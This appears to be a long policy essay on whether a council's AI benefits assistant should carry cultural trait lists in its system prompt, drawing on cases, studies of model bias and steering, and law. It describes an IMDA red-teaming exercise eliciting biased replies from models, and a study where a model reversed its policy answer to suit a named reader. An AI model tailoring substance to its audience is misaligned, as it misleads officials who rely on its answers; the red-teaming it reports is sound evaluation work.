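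Trainers found it hard to keep to this distinction. The one who used the example about families then questioned a nurse of Mexican descent, who turned out to have six brothers and sisters, and the room burst out laughing. The exercise was supposed to discourage assumptions, but it confirmed one. At another workshop, a quiz awarded points for knowing that information about a group can't predict what a patient believes, but it also included a question about why Asian cultures are resistant to surgery.

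In an exercise for medical interpreters, three interpreters from Mexico agreed that the evil eye was a traditional illness but disagreed about what it was. A colleague from Spain explained that in some parts of Spain it requires bad intentions, whereas in Mexico someone can cause it while meaning well. A single line about the beliefs of "Spanish-speaking patients" would have misled an interpreter about some of them.

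Many of the people Jenks interviewed had concluded that a competent clinician is open-minded, knows that people differ and treats each patient as an individual. She thinks this view has a weakness of its own, because staff who see culture as a set of personal beliefs don't have to ask where the beliefs came from. Health workers often told her that Black patients were refusing insulin because they thought it caused blindness and amputations. Open-minded staff listened to these patients and then persuaded them to take it. Jenks would also have asked why the patients had seen so many friends and relatives with badly controlled diabetes.

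Her evidence comes from one region about twenty years ago, and she observed training rather than treatment, so she can't show that any patient did worse. But her objection applies to an obvious fix for the council's prompt. If officials replaced the lines on character with "treat every resident as an individual", a woman who works days might write that Tuesday is difficult, and the assistant might politely offer her Wednesday at the same time. A line in the prompt saying that the office is open on Thursday evenings would help her more.

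### Cultural facts and missing cultures in language models

To collect data that will give models cultural knowledge, some researchers search social media for statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted", which is also the form of a trait list. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) similarly argue in *Culture is Not Trivia* that such projects can only collect stereotypes.

The reasoning comes from the linguistic idea of indexicality, the way a habit comes to signal membership of a group. Many people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", so the word is evidence of where a speaker comes from, which makes it a first-order index. Once people notice the habit, "Midwesterners say pop" itself becomes cultural knowledge, a higher-order index. Texts about a culture contain this second kind of knowledge. They record the habits that somebody noticed and thought worth mentioning,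 perhaps in a post about culture shock, and omit the rest.

A description can also persist after the facts behind it have changed. People describe "authentic" residents of Pittsburgh as unpretentious, hospitable and fond of sport. This image goes back to the industrial city's immigrant working class, but many residents now work in health care or higher education.

But a stereotype in the linguist's sense is a habit that people talk about, and what they say may be true, as it is for "pop". So the argument shows that these collections are selective and easily become outdated, not that every item is false. It applies to an official who writes down what people commonly say about the town, but not to a survey that records how residents actually refuse an appointment.

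Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 28% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged that their categories were too coarse to capture differences within a group. In 12%, they acknowledged that their data were static although culture changes.

Removing cultural descriptions from a prompt would leave the model's own omissions in place. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish between erasure by omission, where a culture doesn't appear, and erasure by simplification, where the model shows only one side of it. To measure simplification, they had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three people marked the themes in each. The economy came up in about 20% of descriptions of African cities, significantly more than for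 any other continent. Culture came up in 21% of them, significantly less than for cities in Europe and the Americas.

To measure omission, they sent a later model, PaLM 2, 280 requests for a city to visit that mentioned interests such as art, museums or history. None of the replies named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. About 49% named one in Southern Europe. The model often named cities in Southern Asia only when the user wanted a spiritual journey. The missing regions aren't all errors, since Rome can be a reasonable answer for somebody who asks for a single city with great art. Both models are also now old. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) says that the field still lacks a systematic way to measure which cultures are most prone to erasure.

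*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 texts that models produced from different varieties of English, and found that the models had removed an average of 10.26% of the cultural markers. Politeness conventions, honorifics and words that mark a relationship disappeared 1.9 times as often as distinctive vocabulary. If an assistant summarises a resident's message for an official, it could therefore drop the words that show whether "Tuesday could be difficult" was a refusal. Prompts that told the models to preserve the markers reduced the losses by 29%, without making any claim about what members of a minority are like.

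### A child who stood to attention

Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old girl from Ivory Coast, died in a London hospital on 25 February 2000 after months of ill-treatment. A court jailed her great-aunt, Marie-Thérèse Kouao, and Kouao's partner, Carl Manning, for life for her murder, and ministers then appointed Lord Laming to lead an inquiry (The National Archives, *Records of The Victoria Climbié Inquiry*). The government published Laming's report on 28 January 2003 (Hansard, 2003).

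Lisa Arthurworrey, the social worker responsible for the case, knew that Victoria stood to attention in front of Kouao and took this as a sign of the respect found in African-Caribbean families. Community Care's *Institutional racism and the stereotyping of ethnic minority* reports that Arthurworrey told the inquiry she had been wrong. Victoria was from west Africa, and her parents told the inquiry that she did not stand like that at home. Community Care also reported that the parents' barrister, Margo Boye-Anawoma, said marks on the girl's body had been attributed to an African upbringing.

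Arthurworrey needed no written list to make this mistake, but it shows how a generalisation can make a warning sign look normal. How far a behaviour should raise suspicion depends on a ratio:

strength of the evidence = share of terrified children who behave this way ÷ share of other children who do

Suppose that 80% of children who are terrified of a carer stand to attention, and 10% of other children do. Seeing a child stand to attention should then multiply the odds that the child is terrified by eight. If a social worker believes that 40% of children in a certain culture stand that way out of respect, seeing it should only double the odds. If she takes "children in these families show respect" to mean that about 80% do, seeing it should not change the odds.

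A more accurate list would not necessarily have saved Victoria. If a profile of Ivorian families had mentioned respect for elders, a social worker could have made the same mistake with more confidence. There were other failures too. The inquiry identified at least 12 chances to save her, and the University of Edinburgh's *Victoria Climbié dies* lists problems with assessment, communication, skills and resources that earlier inquiries had also found.

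Laming insisted in his report that a child's need for safety is the same whatever her background. The Children Act 2004 reorganised child protection in England. Dutt, a speaker at a conference on race and child protection, criticised the idea that social workers should be cultural experts. She said it reduced culture to "tick-box stuff" and did clients a great disservice.

### A textbook passage about pain

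In October 2017 the publisher Pearson apologised for a passage in *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning*, after readers shared a picture of it online. The passage, on how patients from different groups respond to pain, said that Black patients often report more intense pain than others, that Jewish patients may be vocal and demanding, and that Native Americans may pick a sacred number when asked to rate their pain.

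Of the four cases, this is the closest to a trait list in a prompt, because an institution wrote the traits down for people who would later serve the public. No particular patient is known to have suffered as a result, but the likely harm is undertreated pain. A nurse who has learned that a group reports more pain than others may discount what the next patient from that group says, and treat pain the patient rates at eight as a six.

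The passage contained hedges such as "may" and "often", but it gave no figures to help a nurse judge how far to rely on it. Pearson said cultural attitudes to pain were an important subject for nurses but that it had presented them inappropriately. It removed the passage from electronic versions and future editions, but copies that students had already bought still contained it.

### Electricity meters on poles

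In a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ hung the meters on poles six or seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at about 1.7 metres. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who kept a shop in the district, complained that she couldn't read her meter and suspected that the company was overcharging her.

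In July 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* that Nikolova could rely on the EU directive against racial discrimination even if she was not Roma, because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. It also listed signs that the company might have acted on ethnic stereotypes, including that it had called the tampering common knowledge instead of producing evidence, and that it had raised every meter in the district, whether or not anyone had tampered with it.

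The Court considered the practice offensive and stigmatising, but left the Bulgarian court to decide whether discrimination had occurred. Even if the company's aims were legitimate, that court would have to ask whether less harmful measures could have protected the network.

The judgment is relevant to prompts because it concerns a rule that treated everybody in a place according to a belief about a group. It wouldn't automatically make the council's line about refusals unlawful, because that line covers the whole town and the directive concerns racial or ethnic origin. "Newer residents are blunt" would be riskier if the newer residents were mostly of one ethnic origin and the line caused them to lose appointments. An official who defended that line as common knowledge would be repeating the company's argument.

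### Parenting tests that ignored culture

Danish authorities made the opposite mistake with families from Greenland, most of whom are Inuit. When a municipality considers taking a child into care, it can order an assessment of the parents' competence, which may include standard psychological tests. In 2022 the Danish Institute for Human Rights criticised the use of tests not adapted to Greenlandic language and culture, because they could make capable parents look incapable.

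The way such a test works explains the danger. A psychologist compares a parent's score with the scores of a reference group:

standard score = (parent's score − reference average) ÷ reference standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, about 7% of the reference group will score more than 1.5 standard deviations below the average, the level that raises concern in this example. If another group scores half a standard deviation lower because the questions are unfamiliar or badly translated, about 16% of its members will fall below that level, even if they are equally good parents. The test contains no stereotype of Greenlanders, but it causes harm because the same answers are taken to mean the same thing for everyone.

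According to figures published in 2022, 5.6% of children with a Greenlandic background in Denmark were in care, compared with about 1% of children with a Danish background. The tests can't explain the whole difference, since poverty and other social problems also affect who enters care. But a parent who is misjudged can lose a child. In November 2024, after such an assessment, a municipality took Keira Alexandra Kronvold's baby two hours after she gave birth. Protests followed in Denmark and Greenland.

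Denmark stopped using the tests on Greenlandic families in May 2025. That August, another municipality removed Ivana Nikoline Brønlund's newborn daughter from her. It had tested the mother because it considered her not Greenlandic enough for the ban to apply. Brønlund was born in Greenland to Greenlandic parents and grew up with an adoptive family. An appeals board reversed the removal the following month.

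Deleting every reference to culture from a prompt could fail people in the same way if the model's defaults suit the majority. But the exemption also had a drawback, because officials had to decide how Greenlandic a mother was before applying it.

### In defence of some prior knowledge

Some medical students Jenks interviewed thought the warnings against stereotypes had gone too far. One argued that a stereotype might be right about 95% of a group, while a doctor who didn't know it would be wrong every time. But few values or habits are that uniform within a country, and even the council's line fits only 70% of residents. A doctor who doesn't know the stereotype also needn't be wrong every time, because they can ask the patient.

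Another student argued more convincingly that medicine always works from a framework. A doctor who sees a patient with chest pain has a short list of causes in mind, so as not to miss one. A third student wanted to remember that sickle cell disease is more common among Black patients. In both examples, the doctor then examines or tests the patient, and the result can overrule the expectation. Prior knowledge seems much safer when it prompts a check like this. Arthurworrey's belief about respect instead gave her a reason to stop looking.

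Trainers also objected that few people still used the method the critics were attacking. When Kleinman and Benson's article came up on an email list for specialists, an anthropologist in Switzerland called their target a bit of a straw man. A colleague in California replied that "cookbook approaches" were still common, partly because trainers often got only an hour or two with clinicians. A consultant had received requests for two or three pages of dos and don'ts for each cultural group. Institutions therefore ask for trait lists partly because they want something short, and system prompts appeal to them for the same reason.

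Published profiles often warn readers not to apply them to individuals. One set of handouts that Jenks collected described Asians, Latinos, Middle Easterners and others, and ended each page with "Do not stereotype your patients." She doubts that this does much good when the rest of the page sorts people into familiar ethnic categories, though her study did not measure whether the warning changed how nurses behaved. A similar warning in a system prompt would be easy to test. The health experiment with Nepali and other norms gives little reason to expect it to work, since two of its models did worse when the prompt stated which norms a user rejected.

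Minorities sometimes want institutions to describe them as a group. When the organisers of a multicultural health conference in California chose talks on African American, Latino, and Asian and Pacific Islander health, a Native American health association complained that its people had been left out. The organisers answered that the conference was meant to teach skills that work with every patient. Jenks points out that such an answer can keep a small population invisible, because American institutions often respond only to group demands.

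Abu-Lughod makes a similar concession about anticolonial movements and some feminists, who have proudly claimed qualities that others looked down on, such as spirituality or care for others. She accepts that this can be provisionally useful for building unity. But it leaves the original division in place and hides differences of class, age and experience within the group.

The council therefore has a reason to involve the newer community before writing anything about it. Its members might want the assistant to mention their funeral rites but object to any statement about bluntness. They might also disagree among themselves, as the Mexican interpreters did about the evil eye, so one community leader's approval would not be enough.

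### How far a staff handbook resembles a prompt

In both a handbook and a system prompt, an institution condenses its picture of the public into a few lines and expects others to apply them to people the writers will never meet. The main difference is that a reader can put a handbook aside. Dorothy Franks, who ran a cultural competence programme at a medical school, had used a health company's books on African American, Latino and Asian patients. Franks, who is African American, found that some of the book about her own group worked and some didn't, and she was reluctant to use the series again.

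The Climbié case shows the risk of relying on this discretion. Arthurworrey was free to drop her assumption about respect but kept it. A model may also depart from its prompt, but the experiments on conflicting instructions found no consistent pattern in when it does. A council therefore can't count on the assistant to ignore a line in the prompt exactly when that line is wrong about someone.

A prompt also makes errors more uniform. Suppose ten clerks share a handbook and two of them take its line about refusals literally. A plain speaker who sees a randomly chosen clerk on each of three occasions has a 0.8% chance of being misread every time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). An assistant whose prompt leads it to misread her usual phrasing may well do so on all three occasions. Changing the wording might help her, but she has no way of knowing that.

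The great advantage of a prompt is that a council can delete a sentence before the next resident writes in. Pearson couldn't retrieve the textbooks students already had, and CHEZ would have had to lower its meters. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and a resident who loses an appointment lacks the kind of evidence that outsiders could examine in each of the four cases. Readers could photograph the textbook, Nikolova could see the meters, Laming could question the social worker, and Danish parents and their lawyers could challenge an assessment that named the tests.

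Correcting a prompt also does not help people it has already harmed. To find them, the council would need to keep every dated version of the prompt and records of the conversations held under each. Officials could then look up everyone who wrote "Tuesday could be difficult" while the line was in the prompt, and ask whether they had meant to come.

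## Alternatives to a fixed list, and what is known about each

Besides keeping or deleting its two lines on character, the council could replace them with facts, figures, questions or instructions on how to reason, or it could change the model itself. Three tests apply to every option: whether it serves the typical resident, who hedges a refusal; whether it serves residents who differ; and whether people outside the council can check it.

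### Facts and figures

The simplest option is to keep only conventions, law and institutional facts. Anyone can check these lines against the published rules, and none of them misdescribes a resident. But the assistant would then interpret hedged remarks such as "Tuesday could be difficult" by its own defaults, which may not suit the town, and residents who hedge would probably be served worst.

A rule can sometimes replace a trait list. If the council decides that an appointment lapses only when the resident explicitly cancels it, the prompt can state that rule, and the assistant has no reason to guess at anyone's manners. The man who needs a babysitter would keep his slot. But in the example with 1,000 offers, where 70% of residents hedge, 210 people who meant to refuse would also keep slots they never use, while others wait.

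The council could instead keep the generalisation and add its source, date and size: "In the town's March 2026 survey of 600 residents, 70% softened a refusal and 30% said no plainly." The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. A resident could dispute the method, and officials could replace the figure after the next survey.

No experiment appears to have compared a generic sentence with a percentage in a system prompt, but the percentage would probably bring only a modest gain. Hedging is the more common habit with either wording, so a model that must pick one reading of a message will probably pick the same one. The percentage becomes useful when the prompt also includes an instruction for cases of doubt.

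### Asking the resident

Psychiatry has a tested way of asking people about themselves, the Cultural Formulation Interview. The American Psychiatric Association published this set of open questions in 2013 with DSM-5, its diagnostic manual. According to the European Psychiatric Association's *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, the interview has 16 questions, takes around 20 minutes and needs about an hour's training. Clinicians don't need to know in advance what any group believes, because they ask patients how they define their problem, what they think caused it, who supports them, how they have coped so far and what help they want now.

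*Culture hidden in plain sight* (Deshmukh, Lakhani and Paralikar, 2026) describes the international field trial, in which 75 clinicians at 11 sites in six countries used a 14-question version of the interview with 318 patients. The trial found the interview feasible, acceptable and useful overall. Clinicians rated it lower than patients did, and some worried about the time it took and found certain questions difficult.

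*Patients' and clinicians' experiences of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview* (Wallin, Dahlin and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in Sweden. On a scale from −2 to 2, patients rated the interview 0.98 for usefulness and 1.07 for feasibility, while clinicians rated it 1.14 and 0.58. Only half of the patients responded, and the ratings don't show whether the interview improved treatment.

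A randomised trial in Stockholm looked at what clinicians concluded. Wallin, Galanti and colleagues (2022), in *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, compared 134 new patients who had the interview in addition to the usual assessment with 122 who had only the usual assessment. Clinicians diagnosed depression in 33.6% of the first group and 27.9% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results varied with the patient's native language:

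| Diagnosis | Native language | With interview | Usual assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Not Swedish | 42% | 26% |
| Depression | Swedish | 29% | 32% |
| More than one disorder | Not Swedish | 33% | 20% |
| More than one disorder | Swedish | 11% | 29% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant. It was one of 12 such comparisons, so it too may be due to chance. Different clinicians assessed the two groups, and nobody established which diagnoses were correct. The trial is therefore weak evidence that asking improves diagnosis, though it suggests that the same questions may affect some patients differently from others.

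It has been harder to get clinicians to use the interview than to like it. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) describes a large Dutch mental health organisation that built the questions into its intake form and offered an online course, but staff used the interview in only 13.2% of intakes. This problem may not apply to an AI assistant, which wouldn't skip a question because it was busy.

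Deshmukh and colleagues reviewed the experiences of 128 clinicians and found that they regularly heard about family obligations and money worries, but often didn't recognise these as cultural or know what to do with them. Models probably have a similar weakness, since those tested on CCBENCH rarely worked out from a person's habits how to adapt their advice.

A benefits assistant can avoid most of this difficulty by asking something narrower, such as "Can you come on Tuesday, or shall I look for another time?" The answer tells it what to do. Whether to ask depends on the cost of the question compared with the cost of a wrong guess:

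ask if *c* < the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *L* and *p* × *E*

Here *c* is the loss from asking, *p* is the chance that the message is a refusal, *L* is the loss from giving away a slot the resident wanted, and *E* is the loss from keeping a slot nobody will use.

Suppose *L* is 60 minutes of a resident's time, *E* is 30 minutes of a clerk's time, and a question takes one minute. As calculated earlier, *p* is 38%, 58% or 66% in towns where 30%, 70% or 95% of residents hedge. The better guess wastes an average of about 11, 17.5 or 20 minutes per message. Asking takes far less time in all three towns, so it is the better choice whichever town the assistant serves.

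This is a strong argument against the line about refusals, even if it is accurate. The argument is weaker where a question would be slow, intrusive or distressing. For example, an assistant can ask a woman whether she is free on Tuesday much more easily than whether she is afraid of her husband.

### Learning from the conversation

The assistant could also adjust to how a resident writes. In principle, a single message can outweigh any description of the town in the prompt. Suppose there is a 70% chance, before a resident writes anything, that she is someone who usually hedges. Suppose also that hedgers refuse plainly one time in ten, and plain speakers nine times in ten. After one plain "no", the chance that she is a hedger falls to 21% (0.07 ÷ 0.34).

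Current models may not adjust this well. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, conversations moved the answers away from the group's typical values but made some models less accurate about the individual. Many residents also write only once, so the assistant would have nothing to learn from unless it remembered them. Memory also creates a risk, because when Sun and colleagues gave models three facts about a user, the models invented more.

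Adaptation can also change the substance of an answer. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* tested the kinds of prompts that officials might write. One prompt named either a centre-left or a centre-right German politician as the reader and asked which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Changing the name reversed the answer, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based one. Not every test had this result, and the study did not try to measure how often it happens. A council that lets its assistant adapt should limit this to wording and format, so that how a resident expresses herself doesn't affect what she is told about her entitlements.

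This option would be hard for outsiders to check. The prompt might contain only "match the user's style", so they would need records of many conversations to find out how the assistant applies that instruction.

### Reasoning about circumstances

In 2024 AlKhamissi and colleagues proposed "anthropological prompting" in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They had models imitate real survey respondents from Egypt or the United States. The imitations were least accurate for underrepresented groups and on sensitive subjects such as social values. The anthropological prompt told the model to consider the person's circumstances before answering, including family ties, income and personal experience. It also reminded the model that insiders and outsiders may understand a question differently. The prompt brought the model's answers closer to the respondents' own.

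The idea suits a benefits office, because the clinicians missed the Mexican bus driver's circumstances. But a model can more easily imitate a survey respondent whose age, class and education are in the prompt than understand a stranger who has written one sentence.

Later experiments provide only indirect evidence about the method. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) asked GPT-4o 72 two-option survey questions and told it to answer as someone from one of four countries. In one condition it only picked an option, and in another it reasoned first. The table shows how similar its answers were to those of real respondents, with higher values meaning a closer match.

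| Country | Option only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Reasoning helped a little for every country, although the margins of error overlapped. The prompt was a general instruction to reason and didn't mention anyone's circumstances.

The reasoning that models write can also be too general to help. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, had four models analyse a statement and then decide whether people in a given country would recognise it as a stereotype. The researchers read 320 analyses of statements that a model misjudged when prompted in English but judged correctly when prompted in Dutch. In 31 of GPT-5.2's 41 cases, the English analysis was generic while the Dutch one took the country into account. Llama 3.1 rarely showed this pattern (8 of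 90 cases). An instruction to "consider the person's culture" may therefore produce text that looks thoughtful without using any local knowledge.

A council would do better to name circumstances its staff can act on. "If a time is difficult, offer an evening or telephone appointment" would help the bus driver without making the assistant guess why he can't come.

### Steering the model from inside

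A deployer that runs its own copy of a model can also steer it by changing its internal activity instead of its instructions, as Veselovsky and colleagues did. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a more detailed method based on a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as tea.

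The researchers began with 4,334 statements about 22 places, including England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate entries. Some came from an existing collection of cultural statements, and GPT-4.1 wrote the others. The researchers recorded how strongly each statement activated each feature, then calculated how much the feature's activity reveals about the country:

information = sum of *P*(*a*, *c*) × log [*P*(*a*, *c*) ÷ (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*c*))]

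*a* is the feature's level of activity and *c* is the country. The result is zero if the feature behaves the same way for every country. The researchers kept the most informative features, averaged their activity for each country, and subtracted the average for all the others. They converted this difference back into the model's own numbers to get a direction for the country, and added it at every layer while the model wrote.

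When the prompt named no country and the model was not steered, 60% of the texts from Gemma 2 9B were closest to the American or British profile. An index of this concentration was 0.333, where 0 would mean an even spread over the 22 places. The index fell to 0.115 when the prompt included "I am from" and the country, and to 0.051 with steering alone.

Two language models compared steered texts with texts whose prompts named the country. They judged the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with ties in the rest. Steering also produced rarer cultural content in 53% of comparisons and less rare content in 17%. The benefit varied by country. Steered texts won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 of 25 for Egypt, where they lost 11. When the prompt also named the country, steered texts for Egypt won 13 comparisons and lost 5.

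These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For each country, the researchers chose the weakest steering that scored higher than naming the country while keeping the text fluent. If they made that choice using the same writing tasks as the final comparison, steering had an advantage. No one from the 22 places judged the texts, and rare content isn't necessarily accurate.

The method also reflects what people choose to write about a culture. One feature specific to Russia concerned sanctions and geopolitics, which are common topics in writing about Russia but reveal little about how a Russian would turn down an appointment.

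Khanuja and colleagues warn that using country as a proxy for culture flattens the diversity within each country and risks essentialising identity. They also warn that steering too strongly could produce caricatures, and they recommend involving the communities concerned. The same method would work with smaller groups, but this could make matters worse, because a council could compute and apply a steering direction for "newer residents" without writing any text that people could read and challenge.

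### Alignment in both directions

All the options so far focus on changing the assistant. Bravansky and colleagues argue that alignment should work in both directions, because the values people bring to an AI system depend on what the system is for, and how people use it affects its behavior. They want developers to ask which values matter for a particular system and let its users help shape the interaction, instead of taking values from a general survey.

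Their experiment supports only part of this argument. Besides the two conditions in the table, they had GPT-4o express opinions in settings such as a radio interview or a blog post. Between 29% and 40% of these replies contained no classifiable answer, compared with under 2% when the model just picked an option. The format clearly affects the replies, but no users took part, so the experiment can't show that involving them makes a system better.

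The argument nevertheless exposes a gap in the council's evidence. Even a careful survey of how residents refuse each other's invitations may not predict how they write to a chatbot, since someone who would never say no to a neighbour might readily type it to a machine. The council should therefore study messages to the assistant itself. It could also let residents choose between short and more tactful replies, although people who never look at the settings would still get the default.

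### How the options compare

| Option | Typical resident | Residents who differ | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules only | Hinted refusals may go unnoticed | No stereotype in the prompt, but the model's defaults remain | Easy, by comparison with the law |
| Asking | Served, at the cost of an extra message | Served, if the assistant acts on the answer | Easy, by testing ambiguous replies |
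| Adapting to the conversation | Uncertain with current models | Could help after one clear message | Hard without conversation records |
| Dated figures | Served while the survey is current | Depends on what the model does with the smaller figure | Easy, if the survey is public |
| Reasoning about circumstances | Probably some benefit | Could help, but the model may invent circumstances | The wording is easy to check, the effect is not |
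| Steering | More local content, untested on manners | Risky, since one direction represents everybody | Hard without access to the model |
| Two-way alignment | Depends on who takes part | Depends on whether minorities take part | Possible, if the council publishes what it heard |

The best starting point is to give the assistant facts about the office and have it ask people about themselves, so that it doesn't have to guess about either. Figures would be more useful to staff deciding which questions the assistant should ask than to the assistant itself.

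### Drafting and publishing

Residents could help to write the prompt, but the council would have to choose them carefully. If it invited 12 people at random from a town where 15% belong to a minority, there would be a 14% chance of having nobody from the minority (0.85 to the power of 12) and a 44% chance of having at most one. Reserving several places for the minority would solve this and could also let officials see where its members disagree.

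The panel should judge replies as well as wording. Most people would accept a line such as "be respectful", but they may disagree sharply about a reply written under it, such as a letter that takes three paragraphs to turn down a claim. Respondents to the Swiss survey on Apertus had to accept or reject eight clauses at once, which shows the limits of asking people to approve a finished text. No trial appears to have tested whether prompts that residents help to write serve them better.

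Publication would let others check the result. AlgorithmWatch found that public registers in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom identify particular AI tools but give limited information about how those tools influence decisions. New Scientist obtained seven prompts that a British minister had typed, but the government rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious". The German digital ministry answered a similar request by saying that its minister had not used chatbots in his official role, although he had told a newspaper that he often used one for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts.

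A council's system prompt should be easier to release because it is a single text that belongs to an institution. The council could publish each version with its dates and a short reason for every line. A belief about residents is most likely to show in those reasons, such as the reason for telling the model to explain a decision before stating it.

### Testing for bias in nine countries

Somebody also has to test the assistant's replies, for example by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised a red-teaming exercise in late 2024 with partner institutes in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes how 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology first listed the stereotypes they knew from home, then voted on which kinds mattered most.

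An outsider would miss much of what is on these lists. Indian participants put caste first, while Vietnamese participants were concerned about bias against the young, since people in Vietnam tend to regard the old as wiser. Thai participants mentioned a belief that southerners are blunter than northerners, which closely resembles the council's possible fifth line.

The experts then tried to get biased replies from four models while behaving like ordinary users. In one sample prompt, the user wondered whether to keep a colleague who might soon be pregnant. Participants reported 2,209 replies, of which trained annotators accepted 1,335 as biased, and 86.1% of those came after a single message. Questions about flattering traits, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. A further 308 people took part online, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their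 3,104 reports.

These numbers don't show how often the models were biased. Participants earned points for success, and the counts leave out unreported replies. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted cases and English prompts the rest, but IMDA notes that participants' language skills affected this difference. The models are also from 2024.

The procedure would still suit a town. Residents, including some from the newer community, could write to the assistant as they normally would, and local people could judge the replies. The council should record every attempt, not just the failures, so that it can calculate a failure rate. It should also look for omissions. IMDA mentions a model that unexpectedly took account of the funeral customs of an indigenous group in Indonesia, which the council's assistant fails to do for its own minority.

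### Models as stereotype detectors

Human testing is expensive, and IMDA is exploring ways to automate it. Spliethöver and colleagues published results in October 2026 that give reason for caution. They tested whether models could tell if a statement was a recognised stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China, using 728 statements that people somewhere recognise as stereotypes.

The models far too often classed statements as recognised stereotypes when they were not. With an English prompt, GPT-5.2 correctly identified only 13% of the statements that are not recognised stereotypes in the American context. Mistral 7B, the best of the three small open models, identified 20.5%. Its figure rose to 42.2% when the researchers wrote the prompt in Chinese, possibly because safety training in English makes models wary of any text that sounds offensive. Further training on ordinary conversations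 in the local language usually helped, but more data did not always produce better results.

Every statement in the experiment was a stereotype somewhere, so it can't show whether a model would flag a harmless line about dates. It does suggest that a model can't reliably identify which beliefs are current in a particular town. Spliethöver and colleagues warn that using such detectors as a benchmark could make biased systems look unbiased. Given the errors these researchers measured, officials might also get so many false alarms that they stop reading them. A model could still produce a list of suspicious lines for residents to judge.

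### What the law requires

Vought's memorandum requires US federal agencies buying a language model to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may also request additional information, including system prompts, if it needs more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model. The vendor gives this information to the agency, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. The Department of Energy (2026) has made the memorandum mandatory policy for its own purchases. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

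Under one of its two principles, developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This is relevant to hidden value claims, though it is debatable whether "Residents value consensus" is such a judgment. Publishing the line would weaken an objection under this principle.

A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause drops most of the earlier wording on "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that a model answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. The government may test the model for bias, and contractors have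 seven days to report a change that materially increases bias.

The General Services Administration's AI contract clause covers chatbots and similar products that process government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Where compliance depends on how an agency configures the model, the contractor must supply guidance and documentation. Because these duties fall on the contractor, they might not apply to a sentence about local manners that an agency's own staff later add to the system prompt.

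Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also classifies systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Public bodies that use them will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the use and inform the people affected. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems to December 2027.

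An assistant that only answers questions and books appointments might not count as high-risk, but one that closes a claim because it mistook a hesitant reply for a refusal would be much more likely to. The Act has no general rule requiring deployers to publish their system prompts, even for high-risk systems. Ordinary discrimination law applies whether or not a system is high-risk, including the directive applied in the judgment on Bulgarian electricity meters.

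### The four lines rewritten

The council could replace its prompt with the following text, which has one line more than the original:

1. Write dates day first, with the month as a word: 3 May 2027.
2. Housing claims go to the municipality (municipal housing rules, last checked 1 December 2026). If the person lives elsewhere, refer them to the municipality where they live.
3. If someone is in a dispute, explain how to settle it informally and how to appeal, and give the deadline. Do not favour either route.
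4. If a reply to an offer could mean yes or no, ask which it is. Do not cancel anything until the answer is clear.
5. When someone asks about help with funeral costs, ask what kind of funeral they are planning, then list the costs that the grant covers.

Changing the line on dates so that the month is written as a word helps people who are used to putting the month first, since "3 May" can't be mistaken for 5 March. It makes dates slightly longer, and officials would have to choose the form of the month for each language the assistant uses.

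The line on housing now has a source and a date, so outsiders can check it and officials can see when it needs review. It also covers people from outside the town. But somebody has to check the rules regularly, because an old date would make people doubt a line that is still correct.

The line "Residents value consensus" was removed because it gave the assistant a reason to favour compromise even when a tenant had already tried it. The new line gives everyone the same two routes, a friendly settlement or an appeal, and protects people who might otherwise miss a deadline. Replies will be longer, and some residents who would have been happier settling may choose to appeal.

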